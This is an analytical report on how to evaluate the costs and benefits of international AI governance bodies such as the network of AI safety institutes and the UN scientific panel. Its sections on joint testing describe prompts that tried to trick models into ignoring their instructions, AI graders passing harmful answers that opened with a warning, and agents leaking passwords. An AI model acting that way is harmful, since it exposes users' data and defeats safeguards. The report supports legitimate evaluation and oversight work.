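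This was advice to the General Assembly, so the office's actual spending may have differed from the proposed figures. An evaluator also should not count the whole $3.4 million as a cost of the Panel, because the office works on other digital issues too. But the timing is awkward, because eight months after its advisers had called for a smaller office, the General Assembly created two new bodies for existing staff to support.

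Those existing resources have since shrunk. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, put the UN's regular budget for 2026 at $3.45 billion, $270 million less than in 2025, with 2,900 posts cut. In February 2026 a journalist asked Guterres how a system with no money would support the Panel. He said he was sure there would be many ways to find funding, because the purpose was of global interest. In April, ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance at Palexpo, Geneva, Switzerland* (2026) invited governments and organisations to help pay for the Dialogue, without mentioning a sum.

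Donations are easier to trace than borrowed staff because the resolution calls for voluntary contributions to be public. The technology office's predecessor received $5.27 million between January 2021 and November 2024, including $1.79 million from the EU and $1.5 million from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. However, the United Nations found that many small grants increase overheads and make its staff spend more time on process.

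The UN's totals for its meetings and reports have similar gaps. In 2024 the UN held 27,000 meetings, and the Secretariat published more than 1,100 reports. The direct costs, such as editing and translation, came to more than $360 million, over 10% of the regular budget. The UN acknowledged that including research and drafting would raise that figure considerably, but even the higher figure would leave out the salaries of the diplomats who attend the meetings.

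### What summits cost

A summit of political leaders can cost far more than a working meeting. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology spent £27.7 million on the two-day summit at Bletchley Park, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. That is about $36 million, enough to run the hypothetical network for seven and a half years. It is also more than half the annual budget of the UK's own institute, by CSIS's 2024 estimate. The figure covers only one department of the host government and excludes the visiting delegations' costs.

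Switzerland plans to spend nearly six million francs on the 2027 summit, which seems modest by comparison. However, the British figure is what a department spent, the Swiss figure is a plan, and the two may not cover the same items. To compare the hosts fairly, an evaluator would need to know what each paid for security, venues and staff, and how much sponsors or local authorities covered.

It is also unclear how much of a summit's cost to attribute to the bodies that come out of it. If governments would have held the Seoul summit anyway, the Network's share is only the extra cost of negotiating its founding statement. If they had met mainly to create the Network, most of the summit's cost would count as a set-up cost.

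### How costs grow with membership

If the invented network doubled to twenty members and five people could still run the secretariat, its total cost would rise from $4.8 million to $8.6 million. Spending on liaison, meetings, travel and testing would double, but secretariat spending would stay the same. The cost per member would fall from $480,000 to $430,000.

The number of contacts between members grows faster than that. A group of *n* members contains *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, or 45 for ten members and 190 for twenty. Suppose each liaison officer spends five days a year on each of the other members, comparing methods and sorting out differences. With ten members, this takes 45 of the officer's 220 working days. With twenty it takes 95, and with 45 members it takes the entire year. The ledger would still list one liaison post per member, so the strain would first appear as slow replies or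 unlogged help from evaluators.

A secretariat can prevent much of this. If each institute deals with the secretariat instead of with every other institute, 20 members need only 20 links. Suppose each link takes five days a year at each end. For 10 members, the secretariat then saves 350 days, worth about $320,000, well short of its $1 million cost. For 20 members, it saves 1,700 days, worth about $1.5 million. On these assumptions, the saved time alone covers the secretariat's cost once the network has 17 members. A smaller network needs another reason to have one.

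Members also differ in how much help they need. CSIS warned that countries without technical expertise could raise the cost of collaboration, and suggested that the Network might require new members to have a minimum level of expertise and capacity. If an experienced institute lent an evaluator for 30 days to guide a newcomer through its first joint test, the help would cost about $27,000. CSIS also gave a reason to accept such costs, which is that developing countries might point out risks that existing members had missed.

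## Costs that appear in no budget

Even a complete budget records an evaluator's day only at what the institute pays for it, and omits harm that happens outside the meetings. Coordination can take scarce experts away from better work, duplicate other bodies, delay or weaken a text, leak sensitive material, and make governments feel safer than they are. Because the accounts don't show these effects, anyone assessing a coordination body has to look for signs of them.

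### Diverted expertise

CSIS observed in 2024 that the G7, the UN, the OECD and others all drew on the same "small (though growing)" community of government staff with credible expertise in AI governance and safety. Many of the larger initiatives relied on diplomats without much technical knowledge, so the institutes' specialists were likely to be in demand there too.

A day of a specialist's time can cost an institute more than the day's salary. Few people have the skills to replace an absent evaluator, so a test usually goes unrun that day. The $909 in the ledger would be the full cost only if the institute could immediately find a replacement at the same pay. If the institute would pay $1,818 for one more day of skilled testing, that is the day's *shadow price*, the value an appraisal gives to something when its market price understates how scarce it is.

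In the invented network, experts and evaluators spend 6.8 staff-years on meetings and joint tests, which the ledger values at their salary cost of $1.36 million. Valuing that time at twice salary raises the network's total cost from $4.8 million to $6.16 million and cuts its net gain from £1.3 million to about £260,000. The net gain falls to zero at 2.25 times salary.

The calendar for summer 2026 gives an idea of the demand on staff. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a think tank briefing, lists a US-led summit on AI supply chains in late June, then the UN Dialogue, a UN forum on the information society, China's World AI Conference and several days of Asia-Pacific meetings, all by 25 July. The Network also met in Seoul in July. The UN Dialogue and the information society forum took place in Geneva in the same week, which reduced travel but not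 the number of staff needed.

A government with 30 specialists can send one to each meeting and keep testing, but a government with two must either miss most meetings or stop its other work for a month. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) noted that many countries lack the skills and institutions to govern AI even where they have the political will. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argued that the growing number of high-level AI events had helped to sideline many of those countries' priorities.

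When the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel, 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. Envoy Magazine's *The Illusion of Inclusion* reported that small island states and smaller African countries were disproportionately absent. This is weak evidence that these states are overstretched, because governments miss votes for many reasons.

CSIS offered an observation without a count, and the institutes have changed since 2024. But expertise was evidently still short in July 2026, when the AI Security Institute highlighted French advice on what evaluators should prioritise when time, computing and expertise are limited. Attendance lists would be better evidence than CSIS's observation, since the same names would keep appearing on them. An institute's testing schedule would be better still. If evaluators repeatedly postpone or shorten tests in the weeks around international meetings, coordination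 is probably displacing those tests.

Defenders reply that pooling saves more expert time than it uses, because institutes can divide up research that each would otherwise do alone. An evaluator can check this by counting working days, without putting a price on expert time. Pooling saves as much time as it uses, 6.8 staff-years, if each of the ten members avoids about 150 days of similar specialist work a year.

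Sending delegations without technical experts may also waste the time of everyone who attends. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recalled that a US-China meeting in Geneva stalled in 2024. They want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts. For members with very few experts, CSIS suggested a lighter load, with mature institutes doing more of the work and newer ones making specialised contributions.

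### Overlap between forums

Bodies multiply partly because adding one can be easier than changing or closing another, a point that *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) takes from earlier research on institutions. Governments may also prefer a forum they can shape. In July 2026 alone, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, and ITU helped launch an AI commission with roughly 44 members.

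The UN has the same problem internally. In 2024, officials gave the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions a list of five groups that coordinate UN agencies and whose work involves digital technology.

| Group | Founded | Members | Secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Executives Board for Coordination | 1946 | Heads of UN organisations | Its own |
| High-level Committee on Programmes | 2000 | Senior staff from the same organisations | None listed |
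| Group on the Information Society | 2006 | 39 agencies | ITU, with three others in rotation |
| Task team on science, technology and innovation | 2015 | 47 UN entities | Two UN economic bodies |
| Working Group on Artificial Intelligence | 2020 | Any interested member or observer of the High-level Committee | ITU and UNESCO |

Many agencies probably belong to several of these groups. Even so, the officials argued that the UN needed its new technology office because no existing entity had a mandate broad enough to coordinate digital work.

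In 2021, the UN surveyed more than 40 of its entities to map their digital activities and received over 500 submissions. This shows how much the UN was doing, but not how much of it was duplication, since two similar submissions could describe separate work, such as training judges and training nurses. The survey also covered digital work in general, of which AI safety is a small part. A second review, in 2023, is more useful because it found overlaps in some areas and gaps in others, such as data governance. Adding bodies had evidently still left some subjects uncovered.

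An evaluator can find real duplication by listing each body's function, users and outputs, and looking for two bodies that do the same job for the same people. Governments that receive two nearly identical questionnaires will usually point this out. The ledger already includes the hours spent in each body's meetings, so overlap mainly adds the work of reconciling what the bodies produce.

In *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) summarised a discussion among officials and specialists, some of whom argued that organisations spend energy reconciling overlapping obligations when they could be improving their practices, and that smaller organisations and public bodies suffer most. Stix pointed out that participants with more resources can join several coordination efforts at once, which gives them more than one chance to get what they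 want.

But the participants in that discussion broadly agreed that the number of AI rules and frameworks was not itself the problem. They suggested publishing maps that show a company when complying with one framework largely satisfies another. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (Chatham House, 2026) also favours linking what already exists, arguing that this could strengthen countries' collective position but would not counter the technological dominance of the US and China.

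Some duplication also protects against failure. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that a decentralised system can withstand a failure at any single point. If a forum has a 20% chance of failing in a given year, and failure would cost its members £10 million, adding a second forum that fails independently reduces the chance of losing both to 4%, an expected saving of £1.6 million a year. If both would fail for the same reason, such as the US leaving, the second forum adds no protection.

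The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report are only partly independent, because Yoshua Bengio helps to lead both. Participants in a July 2026 discussion summarised by Brookings thought the two reports covered a shared set of risks. That agreement is much more valuable if the experts reached it separately than if the same people wrote both reports.

### Delay and dilution

When every member has to agree, the slowest member can delay a decision and the most reluctant can determine what it contains. The Network began with no formal leader, and its members either decided by consensus or opted in to projects. CSIS thought consensus could build goodwill but make meaningful collective action difficult. A larger membership makes this worse because, as Stix noted, a coordinating body may spend longer reaching a common understanding before it can act.

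The Network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, about 20 months after its first meeting in November 2024. Brookings' briefing cites the UN Panel's estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, systems could handle tasks between seven and 32 times as long by the end of those 20 months. The members still had not agreed on how to test AI agents in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face breach.

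Consensus does not explain all 20 months, because members also had to organise themselves and run joint tests, and they published a list of agreed practices in February 2026. One agency working alone was not years ahead either. The guidance builds on a US document, and NIST still had draft testing guidance out for comment that February. A fair estimate of the delay would count only the time a usable draft spent waiting for members to agree, which the evaluator can work out from the dates on successive drafts.

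Delay is expensive when methods go out of date quickly. Suppose a guide would save institutes £50,000 a month and stay current for 24 months after its first usable draft. Ten months of negotiation after that draft would cost £500,000 in lost savings, because publishing the guide later would not keep it current any longer.

An evaluator can also check whether negotiation weakened a text by comparing the first draft with the final version and listing every commitment that disappeared, lost its deadline or changed from "will" to "may". A specialist should then review the list, because some deletions improve a text.

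More than 90 countries, including the US and China, signed the declaration at the New Delhi summit. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) criticised it for having no mechanism to track its voluntary commitments. Omitting that mechanism may have made the declaration easier to sign, but only the drafts or the negotiators could confirm that, not the final text alone.

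The UN Dialogue faced similar doubts. Before it met, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) warned against reducing it to "two days of scripted national statements". The Center proposed six outcomes, including a global framework for evaluating advanced AI, and wanted governments to work on them across the first two sessions. More than one participant in the Brookings discussion thought the first session gave governments in the Global South their first genuine opportunity to shape the direction of AI governance, while others found the session's discussion abstract.

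Defenders say that a meeting can matter without producing a strong text. Komaitis (2026), in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, compares the Dialogue to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 meeting in Geneva, which produced no grand agreement but showed that rivals could talk. One famous success, chosen with hindsight, is little evidence of how often such meetings help.

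A better argument for patience is that new institutions are hard to change once governments have set them up, so a rushed decision can cause problems for years. Members can also avoid some of the delay. Chatham House recommends developing solutions in small groups and using major gatherings to expand them later. The Canadian, French and Singaporean institutes have each published advice on testing under their own names, which doesn't require agreement among all ten members.

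### Disclosure of sensitive material

Institutes must share some information to compare methods, and the more people who see it, the more likely it is to leak. If each member has an independent 1% chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 9.6% with ten members and 18% with twenty.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that before sharing anything with the Network, the two institutes check whether it could include a company's proprietary information and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. An institute would share information that raises neither concern. It would hold back the rest for now, though it might still share it with a trusted ally, and would decide unclear cases one at a time.

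| Treatment | What Thurnherr would include |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute, standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research results, forecasts of AI capabilities, detailed test methods, test results for released models |
| Hold back from the Network | Access to unreleased models and their test results, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, model weights and other company secrets |

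An institute that overshares could also lose its access to models. Thurnherr warned that companies might stop giving information to an institute that mishandled it, unless the law compelled them to continue.

Institutes need detailed test methods to reproduce each other's results, but those methods may explain how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default, with exceptions for material that could cause harm or spoil a test. Evaluators would withhold datasets containing dangerous information, such as instructions for making weapons, and details of how they got around a model's safeguards. They would also withhold a large part of each test set, because developers may train later models on published questions. A model trained on those questions can get a high score without being any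 better at new problems.

The Canadian institute would still give some audiences more detail than others. Evaluators could securely send details of a way around a model's safeguards to its developer or to members of the Network, but not publish them. If a dataset is too dangerous to share, they could explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps add artificial examples. The institute would thus trust the Network with material that Thurnherr would release only case by case.

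Neither approach fully protects a test from the company whose model is being tested. *Mutual privacy* means evaluators and companies can both protect their secrets during a test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect these secrets poorly, especially those of evaluators.

An evaluator can detect leaked test questions by comparing scores. If a model answers 90% of the shared questions correctly but only 70% of similar questions the institute withheld, it has probably trained on the shared set. Lost trust is harder to detect, though one sign might be that a company starts offering later or more limited access after its results reach other governments. The Canadian institute calls training data contamination a well-established problem, but the case for expecting leaks through the Network is more speculative.

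Defenders of sharing can point out that secrecy has drawbacks too, because other institutes cannot trust or compare results they cannot check. For ordinary test questions, the risk of sharing may be worth taking. If a shared test set cost $300,000 to build and a leak would make it useless, a 9.6% annual chance of a leak means an expected loss of about $29,000 a year. But leaked instructions for a cyberattack could cause more dollars of damage than the network's whole budget, so an institute should be far more cautious about sharing those, even if a leak is unlikely.

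### False assurance

A visible body can persuade people that someone is dealing with a problem when nobody is. A minister under pressure to pass a law could point to a summit declaration, and a company could tell legislators that international experts are already working on standards. If these assurances reduce the pressure for stronger measures, the body could do its own work well and still leave the public less safe.

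The clearest evidence would be a committee record or internal memo in which officials cited the body's existence as a reason to delay or drop a stronger measure. Sponsors of failed bills might also describe such cases in interviews. Researchers could test the effect on the public by telling a random half of survey respondents about the Network, then asking all of them whether they support binding rules. Lower support in the informed half would suggest false assurance. Comparing member countries with non-members would be less reliable, because governments that dislike binding rules may be more eager to join voluntary bodies.

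Hickok and colleagues offer indirect evidence that AI summits can displace stronger measures. They describe the summits as often closer to trade shows than to forums for serious discussion of governance. A declaration with more than 90 signatories and no way to track their promises could easily reassure people too much, but this does not show that any government dropped a stronger measure because of it.

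However, international safety reports with no legal force seem to have helped people write binding rules in two cases. According to Brookings, the incident-reporting provisions in California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI, draw partly on the International AI Safety Report. Participants in the same discussion said that risk categories from the international safety reports appear in Chinese AI law.

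Not everyone who works on the existing bodies is satisfied with them, since Bengio backed the scientists' call for a new one in October 2026. But scientists who follow the subject closely are probably the hardest to falsely reassure, so their views are a poor guide to what legislators or voters think.

A small effect on the chance of passing a stronger law could change the verdict on the invented network. Suppose the law would be worth £130 million to the network's ten members. If the network makes the law one percentage point less likely to pass, the expected loss is £1.3 million, which cancels the network's net gain, while an increase of one point would double that gain. Without interviews or a survey to establish whether the network makes the law more or less likely, the evaluator should report both results.

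## Measuring what the members produce together

After adding up the costs, an evaluator has to measure the benefits to members. Tests, guides and reports are easy to count, but they only help if someone acts differently because of them. For each one, the evaluator should name the intended users, the expected change in their behavior, and an indicator (a visible sign that the change has happened).

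| Product | Users | Expected change | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests | The institutes that took part, other testers | They choose settings, graders and translations differently | Revisions to test procedures that staff can trace to an exercise |
| Guidance | Firms and non-profits that test other people's models | They plan, run and report tests as the guide recommends | Share of published test reports that follow its practices |
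| Scientific reports | Legislators, ministries and regulators without testing staff | They base rules and priorities on the findings | Laws and official papers that rely on a specific finding |

Members should fill in a table like this before the work starts. Afterwards it is too easy to pick whichever indicator looks good.

### What the joint tests taught

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes ran the Network's first joint test. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, an openly available model, on three public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they knew that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for strong models, but they wanted to learn about testing together rather than about the model.

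On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's score was 89.9%, the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%. The teams shared their code and logs and found that their software picked out the model's final answer in different ways and allowed different lengths of working. After these differences were fixed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On a reading test, the US team scored 82.7, more than nine points above the UK and five above Singapore, because it chose to spend extra time improving its instructions to the model.

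An institute working alone could have learned some of this. If it had compared its mathematics score with the developer's published one, it might have noticed the gap and looked for a bug. But a secret test of knowledge about biological weapons, for example, has no published score to compare with, so having a second institute run the same test may be the best way to find a mistake.

The US team also tested the model in 14 languages, using worked examples in English only. After discussing the results, the members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer, and they relied on native speakers in their next exercise.

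For that exercise, Singapore led tests of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, according to *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Some prompts sought help with crimes, privacy violations or copyright infringement, and others tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. An AI grader judged the responses, and then people fluent in each language judged them again.

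On average, one model responded acceptably 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against attempts to trick the models. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of these attempts. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

The results about the AI grader depended most on cooperation. The grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones, most commonly because it accepted the warning at the start of a response that went on to give harmful help. Working alone, an institute without Telugu speakers would have had to hire some to learn how far to trust the grader in Telugu, so part of the benefit of cooperation was saving that expense.

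Local knowledge is harder to buy because an institute may not realise it needs any. Canada's reviewers pointed out that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright infringement in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. The percentages are only indicative because Vij and colleagues based them on one run per language, and most languages had few reviewers.

The UK led a cybersecurity part of the same exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes 800 attempts at Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, in English and Korean, and 130,000 attempts at questions from an internal French benchmark. The UK could not have run the French benchmark without France, but the two countries could have arranged that without the network. The members also agreed on their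 instructions and software at the start, which made reviewing the results faster than in the rehearsal. They did not publish the hours saved, so nobody can put a value on them. If each institute logged the time it spent reconciling results, the members could tell after the next exercise whether this work was taking less time.

The third exercise tested AI agents, and its results accompanied a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two sets of tests. In the first, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether they would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were easy to do carelessly, such as posting a file of tweets that included a password.

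The agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. These figures are a poor measure of safety because agents also failed tasks for technical reasons. In English, they did not complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. Translating the agents' software tools caused further errors. The two AI graders were less reliable than in the previous exercise, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language.

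In the second set, the UK, the EU and Australia tested two other models on hacking challenges, and each varied different settings. The choice of benchmark affected success most. Repeating a task more than five times made the results only slightly more certain, so an institute that had planned ten attempts could save about half the computing. One well-equipped institute could have found this out alone, but it would have had to run all the variations itself.

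Both reports name participants from all nine members other than the US. This fits the claim that the US withdrew from joint testing. However, American staff helped analyse the cybersecurity results in February 2025, and the agent exercise used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built.

### Did anyone act differently afterwards?

The agent exercise had shown that agents struggle to handle sensitive data even when the user means no harm, so the institutes of Singapore and South Korea studied the problem more closely. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding new employees. None of the agents completed every task both correctly and safely.

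The institutes also replaced general pass-or-fail verdicts with 5 to 15 specific questions per task, such as whether an email disclosed a password. They scored safety and success separately, so that an agent that broke down before reaching the risky step would not appear safe. Each institute built its own test environment to see whether the choice of environment affected the findings.

This is good evidence that the joint exercise influenced later work, but only inside two institutes that had taken part, and several of the same people worked on both studies. Outside the Network, the evidence is weaker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the multilingual exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) when discussing how safety training can weaken outside English. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists reports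 from the multilingual and agent exercises among its references. Citations show that somebody knew about the work, but it would be more convincing if a developer started testing its safeguards in Kiswahili and its staff said the exercise was the reason.

An evaluator can look for such cases because the translated prompts are public. Australia drew on researchers from five organisations for the multilingual exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The evaluator could start by asking each organisation whether it has used the prompts or the reviewing method since.

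### Guidance, and how to trace its adoption

At their San Diego meeting in December 2025, the Network's members settled on eight general practices, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes. They agreed that testers should:

- decide what a test is for before running it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- match the settings to the purpose
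- check for errors during both design and analysis
- report each test separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state how uncertain the results are and whether they apply outside the test
- consider other languages and cultures.

Few testers would object to any of this, so adoption is hard to detect. A tester who already worked this way would look the same as one who had just adopted it.

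The members left five questions open: whether a test should start from a theory of how an ability could lead to harm, what to prioritise, what to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. The AI Security Institute noted that by July 2026, Singapore had written about testing whole systems, France about priorities and Canada about sharing. Each paper gives one institute's view, so they are progress towards agreement rather than a joint position.

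The guide that followed in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is more specific and much easier to trace. It is for outside testers who run existing benchmarks and let software or another AI model grade the answers. It covers the steps from choosing a benchmark to running the test and finding bugs, but not building a new test, interpreting the results, attacking a model's safeguards, or measuring whether AI helps people cause harm.

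The guide recommends keeping the questions used to improve a test separate from those used for the final score. With a 200-question benchmark, a tester could try out the method on five questions, refine it on 150, and score it on the last 45, which nobody should see beforehand. The guide also recommends checking AI graders against human judgements, which fits what the members learned from the multilingual exercise. Another recommendation is to compare early results with the developer's published scores, which might have exposed the mathematics bug in the first exercise.

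The guide does not cover agent tests either, so most of the lessons about agents will have to appear in another document. Some may be out of date by then. For example, letting the models process more than a million tokens (small pieces of text) per task hardly improved their results in the agent exercise. But the guide links to UK research in which larger token budgets did raise success on cyber tasks, so the limit may have been specific to the two models the members used.

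It is also unclear how much of the guide to credit to the Network. The guide builds on an earlier one from NIST, NIST AI 800-2, and refers readers to it throughout for more detail. NIST had already linked the San Diego consensus to CAISI's work. An evaluator should compare the Network's guide with these earlier documents and credit the Network with whatever is new. Endorsement by ten members may also be a gain, particularly for a testing firm with clients in several countries.

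To see whether testers have adopted the guide, the evaluator could pick five practices that are visible in a published report, such as naming the exact model version or checking the AI grader against people, then score 40 reports from the year before July 2026 and 40 from the year after. A rise from an average of two practices per report to three would show that testers had changed what they do, but it wouldn't show that the guide was the cause. Some testers may have improved their reports to satisfy the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also requires valid and reproducible tests. The advice to separate the questions also draws on an earlier UK protocol.

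Procurement rules would be stronger evidence. If a health ministry buys only AI systems tested according to the guide, suppliers have to follow it or lose the contract. The evaluator can search tender documents for the guide's title and read the clauses around it, since a mention in a list of further reading doesn't require anyone to follow the guide. Standards can have a similar effect once regulators or buyers require them. But they often take years to write, so the guide's absence from them by 2027 would mean little. A review before then could at most show whether testers know the guide exists.

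### Comparing the two scientific reports

The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report both work quickly. The Panel released its preliminary report about four months after its first meeting in March 2026. An assessment takes six to seven years at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and three years at its counterpart for biodiversity, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The Safety Report has had two full editions, while the Panel has not yet published a full report.

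The UN Panel gained some of this speed by skipping layers of review. Governments comment on drafts of the climate and biodiversity reports and approve the summaries. Oweke points out that the long cycles of these reports leave time for thorough checking. The UN Panel does not need governments' approval, and its thematic briefs go through less scrutiny than its annual reports. Governments did not agree on detailed working rules when they created the Panel, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs had to write their own. Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc of developing countries, writes that the bloc wanted governments to have more influence over the Panel and that richer countries opposed this.

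Less government involvement protects the experts from political pressure, but it also makes outside scientific review more important. An evaluator should ask the staff of both reports for records showing how many outsiders read the drafts, how long they had, and how many of their comments changed the text. The evaluator could also pick 30 findings from each report and check how many still hold a year later. If many don't, the writers may have worked too fast, though the field changes so quickly that some findings will go out of date however careful the writers are.

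The Safety Report has the stronger record of use, because California's SB 53 already draws on it. The UN Panel's report has so far mattered mostly inside the UN, where Panel members presented it to the UN Dialogue. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) proposes that the new co-chairs use the Panel's work to guide their consultations with governments. If the "common understandings" that those consultations produce in 2027 rely on specific findings from the Panel, that will be evidence of use.

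Yoshua Bengio is involved in both reports, and they probably share many sources, so a finding that appears in both is only slightly more credible than one that appears in a single report. If, for example, 160 of the 200 studies that the UN Panel cites on a subject also appear in the Safety Report, agreement mostly means that two teams read the same studies in the same way, though a second reading can still catch a mistake. Disagreement between the reports would be more informative because it would show governments where the evidence is weak.

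The better case for having both reports is that they serve different readers and cover different subjects. The UN Panel also examines AI's opportunities and effects on society, and Oweke argues that no similar institution matches its combination of scope, representation and standing. The duplication is therefore mainly in the chapters on risk. An evaluator could ask officials in 20 countries which report they used and for what. If most users of the UN report would not otherwise have used the Safety Report, the UN report is worth writing even where the two overlap. If they were already using the Safety Report, the UN Panel should build on that report's risk chapters and spend its time on other subjects.

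### Putting a value on avoided duplication

Suppose six members of the hypothetical network would each have spent $0.5 million in staff time building the same evaluation. If the network builds it once and shares it, the gross saving is 6 × $0.5 million = $3.0 million, or 15 staff-years at $200,000 each. We don't subtract the cost of the joint test here because it is already in the ledger.

If only three members would have built the evaluation, the saving falls from $3.0 million to $1.5 million, even though all ten members still use the same evaluation. On the earlier assumptions, this could determine whether the network is judged worthwhile. If the $3.0 million was part of the network's £5 million in gains, losing half of it would cut the net gain from £1.3 million to about £150,000.

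Members that would not have built the evaluation still benefit from it, but they presumably decided it was not worth $0.5 million to them. The evaluator should give it a lower value for those members, unless one of them wanted it but lacked the money or staff to build it.

To find out which members would have built the test on their own, the evaluator should look at their work plans and budgets from before the joint exercise. Asking them afterwards is risky, because members that enjoyed working together may claim they would have built it all themselves. The evaluator should also check what each member would have built, since one that would have built a smaller test for $0.2 million saved only that amount.

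Without the multilingual exercise, Kenya would probably not have translated the prompts into Japanese, nor Japan into Kiswahili, so the exercise did not save each member the cost of ten translations. Members may have avoided duplicating the test design, the software and the instructions for reviewers. The comparison between languages was an additional benefit that needs its own estimate.

### Savings for companies

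Compatible tests could also save money for AI companies, which might otherwise have to prepare a model separately for each institute. The estimated saving is the number of models, times the number of additional institutes that test each one, times the company's cost per institute, times the share of that cost that compatibility removes. If five companies each release three models a year, three additional institutes test every model, each test costs the company $50,000, and compatibility removes half of that cost, the companies would together save about $1.1 million a year.

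This figure is less reliable than the estimated saving for institutes because it combines several guesses. If the number of additional institutes, the cost per test and the share removed are all half as large as assumed, the saving is only about $140,000. An institute can check its own staff records, but the evaluator would depend on companies for the cost per test, and they might exaggerate it to discourage testing. Institutes may also repeat a test even when the methods match, since the Network cannot require them to accept each other's results.

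The evaluator should therefore report company savings separately until there are cases to measure. A good case would be a company that gave one set of results to two institutes and could say how many working days that saved.

### Counting activity at the UN Dialogue

According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the first session of the UN Dialogue attracted more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, and 59 side events took place alongside it. An online hub displayed more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives. These figures measure interest and activity, but not whether anyone was better off as a result.

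The 350 entries cannot have resulted from the discussions in Geneva, because the hub stopped taking submissions on 23 June, almost two weeks before the session began. The deadline may have prompted some new promises, while other entries may describe projects already under way.

An evaluator could check a random sample of 50 entries for a start date, a budget and a responsible organisation. If ten of them were new and funded, the full list would contain about 70 such projects. A year later, the evaluator could ask how many of the ten had delivered anything, and whether they would have gone ahead without the Dialogue.

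The 59 side events need a different check, because their organisers may have wanted only to exchange ideas. The evaluator could ask a sample of participants for examples of what they did differently within six months of the event, such as revising a policy or starting a joint project, rather than count speakers.

The Dialogue aims to build shared understanding among governments, and the written submissions offer a way to measure that. In their September 2026 summary of the first session, the co-chairs noted that views still differed on the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. If governments also make submissions before the next session in May 2027, an evaluator can compare what the same governments asked for each time to see whether their positions have moved closer together.

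## Measuring trust and other gains from the process itself

Officials often defend coordination bodies by saying that meetings build trust. They may well be right, but people use "trust" for several different gains, and a body can produce one without the others. An evaluator needs to separate these gains and work out what an increase in each would allow members to do.

### Five gains that people call trust

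| Gain | What it means | What members could newly do |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in intentions | Expecting another member not to exploit what it learns | Send it an unpublished test method, or admit an embarrassing failure |
| Confidence in competence | Expecting its work to be sound | Use its test results without repeating the tests |
| Personal contacts | Knowing who does what and how to reach them | Get an answer the same day without going through a foreign ministry |
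| Shared vocabulary | Meaning the same thing by words such as "incident" | Act on a short warning without first asking what it means |
| Crisis channel | A staffed line with agreed procedures | Send a warning at night and know that someone will read it |

When Singapore's mathematics scores came out low in the Network's first joint test, the doubt was about its software, and nobody questioned its honesty. The US and China probably have the opposite problem, since each knows that the other has capable engineers but worries about what the other would do with sensitive information.

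Personal contacts are the easiest gain to lose because they leave with the person who made them, while a shared vocabulary lasts longer. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose standard terms for classifying nuclear incidents let governments interpret a report without arguing over its meaning during a crisis.

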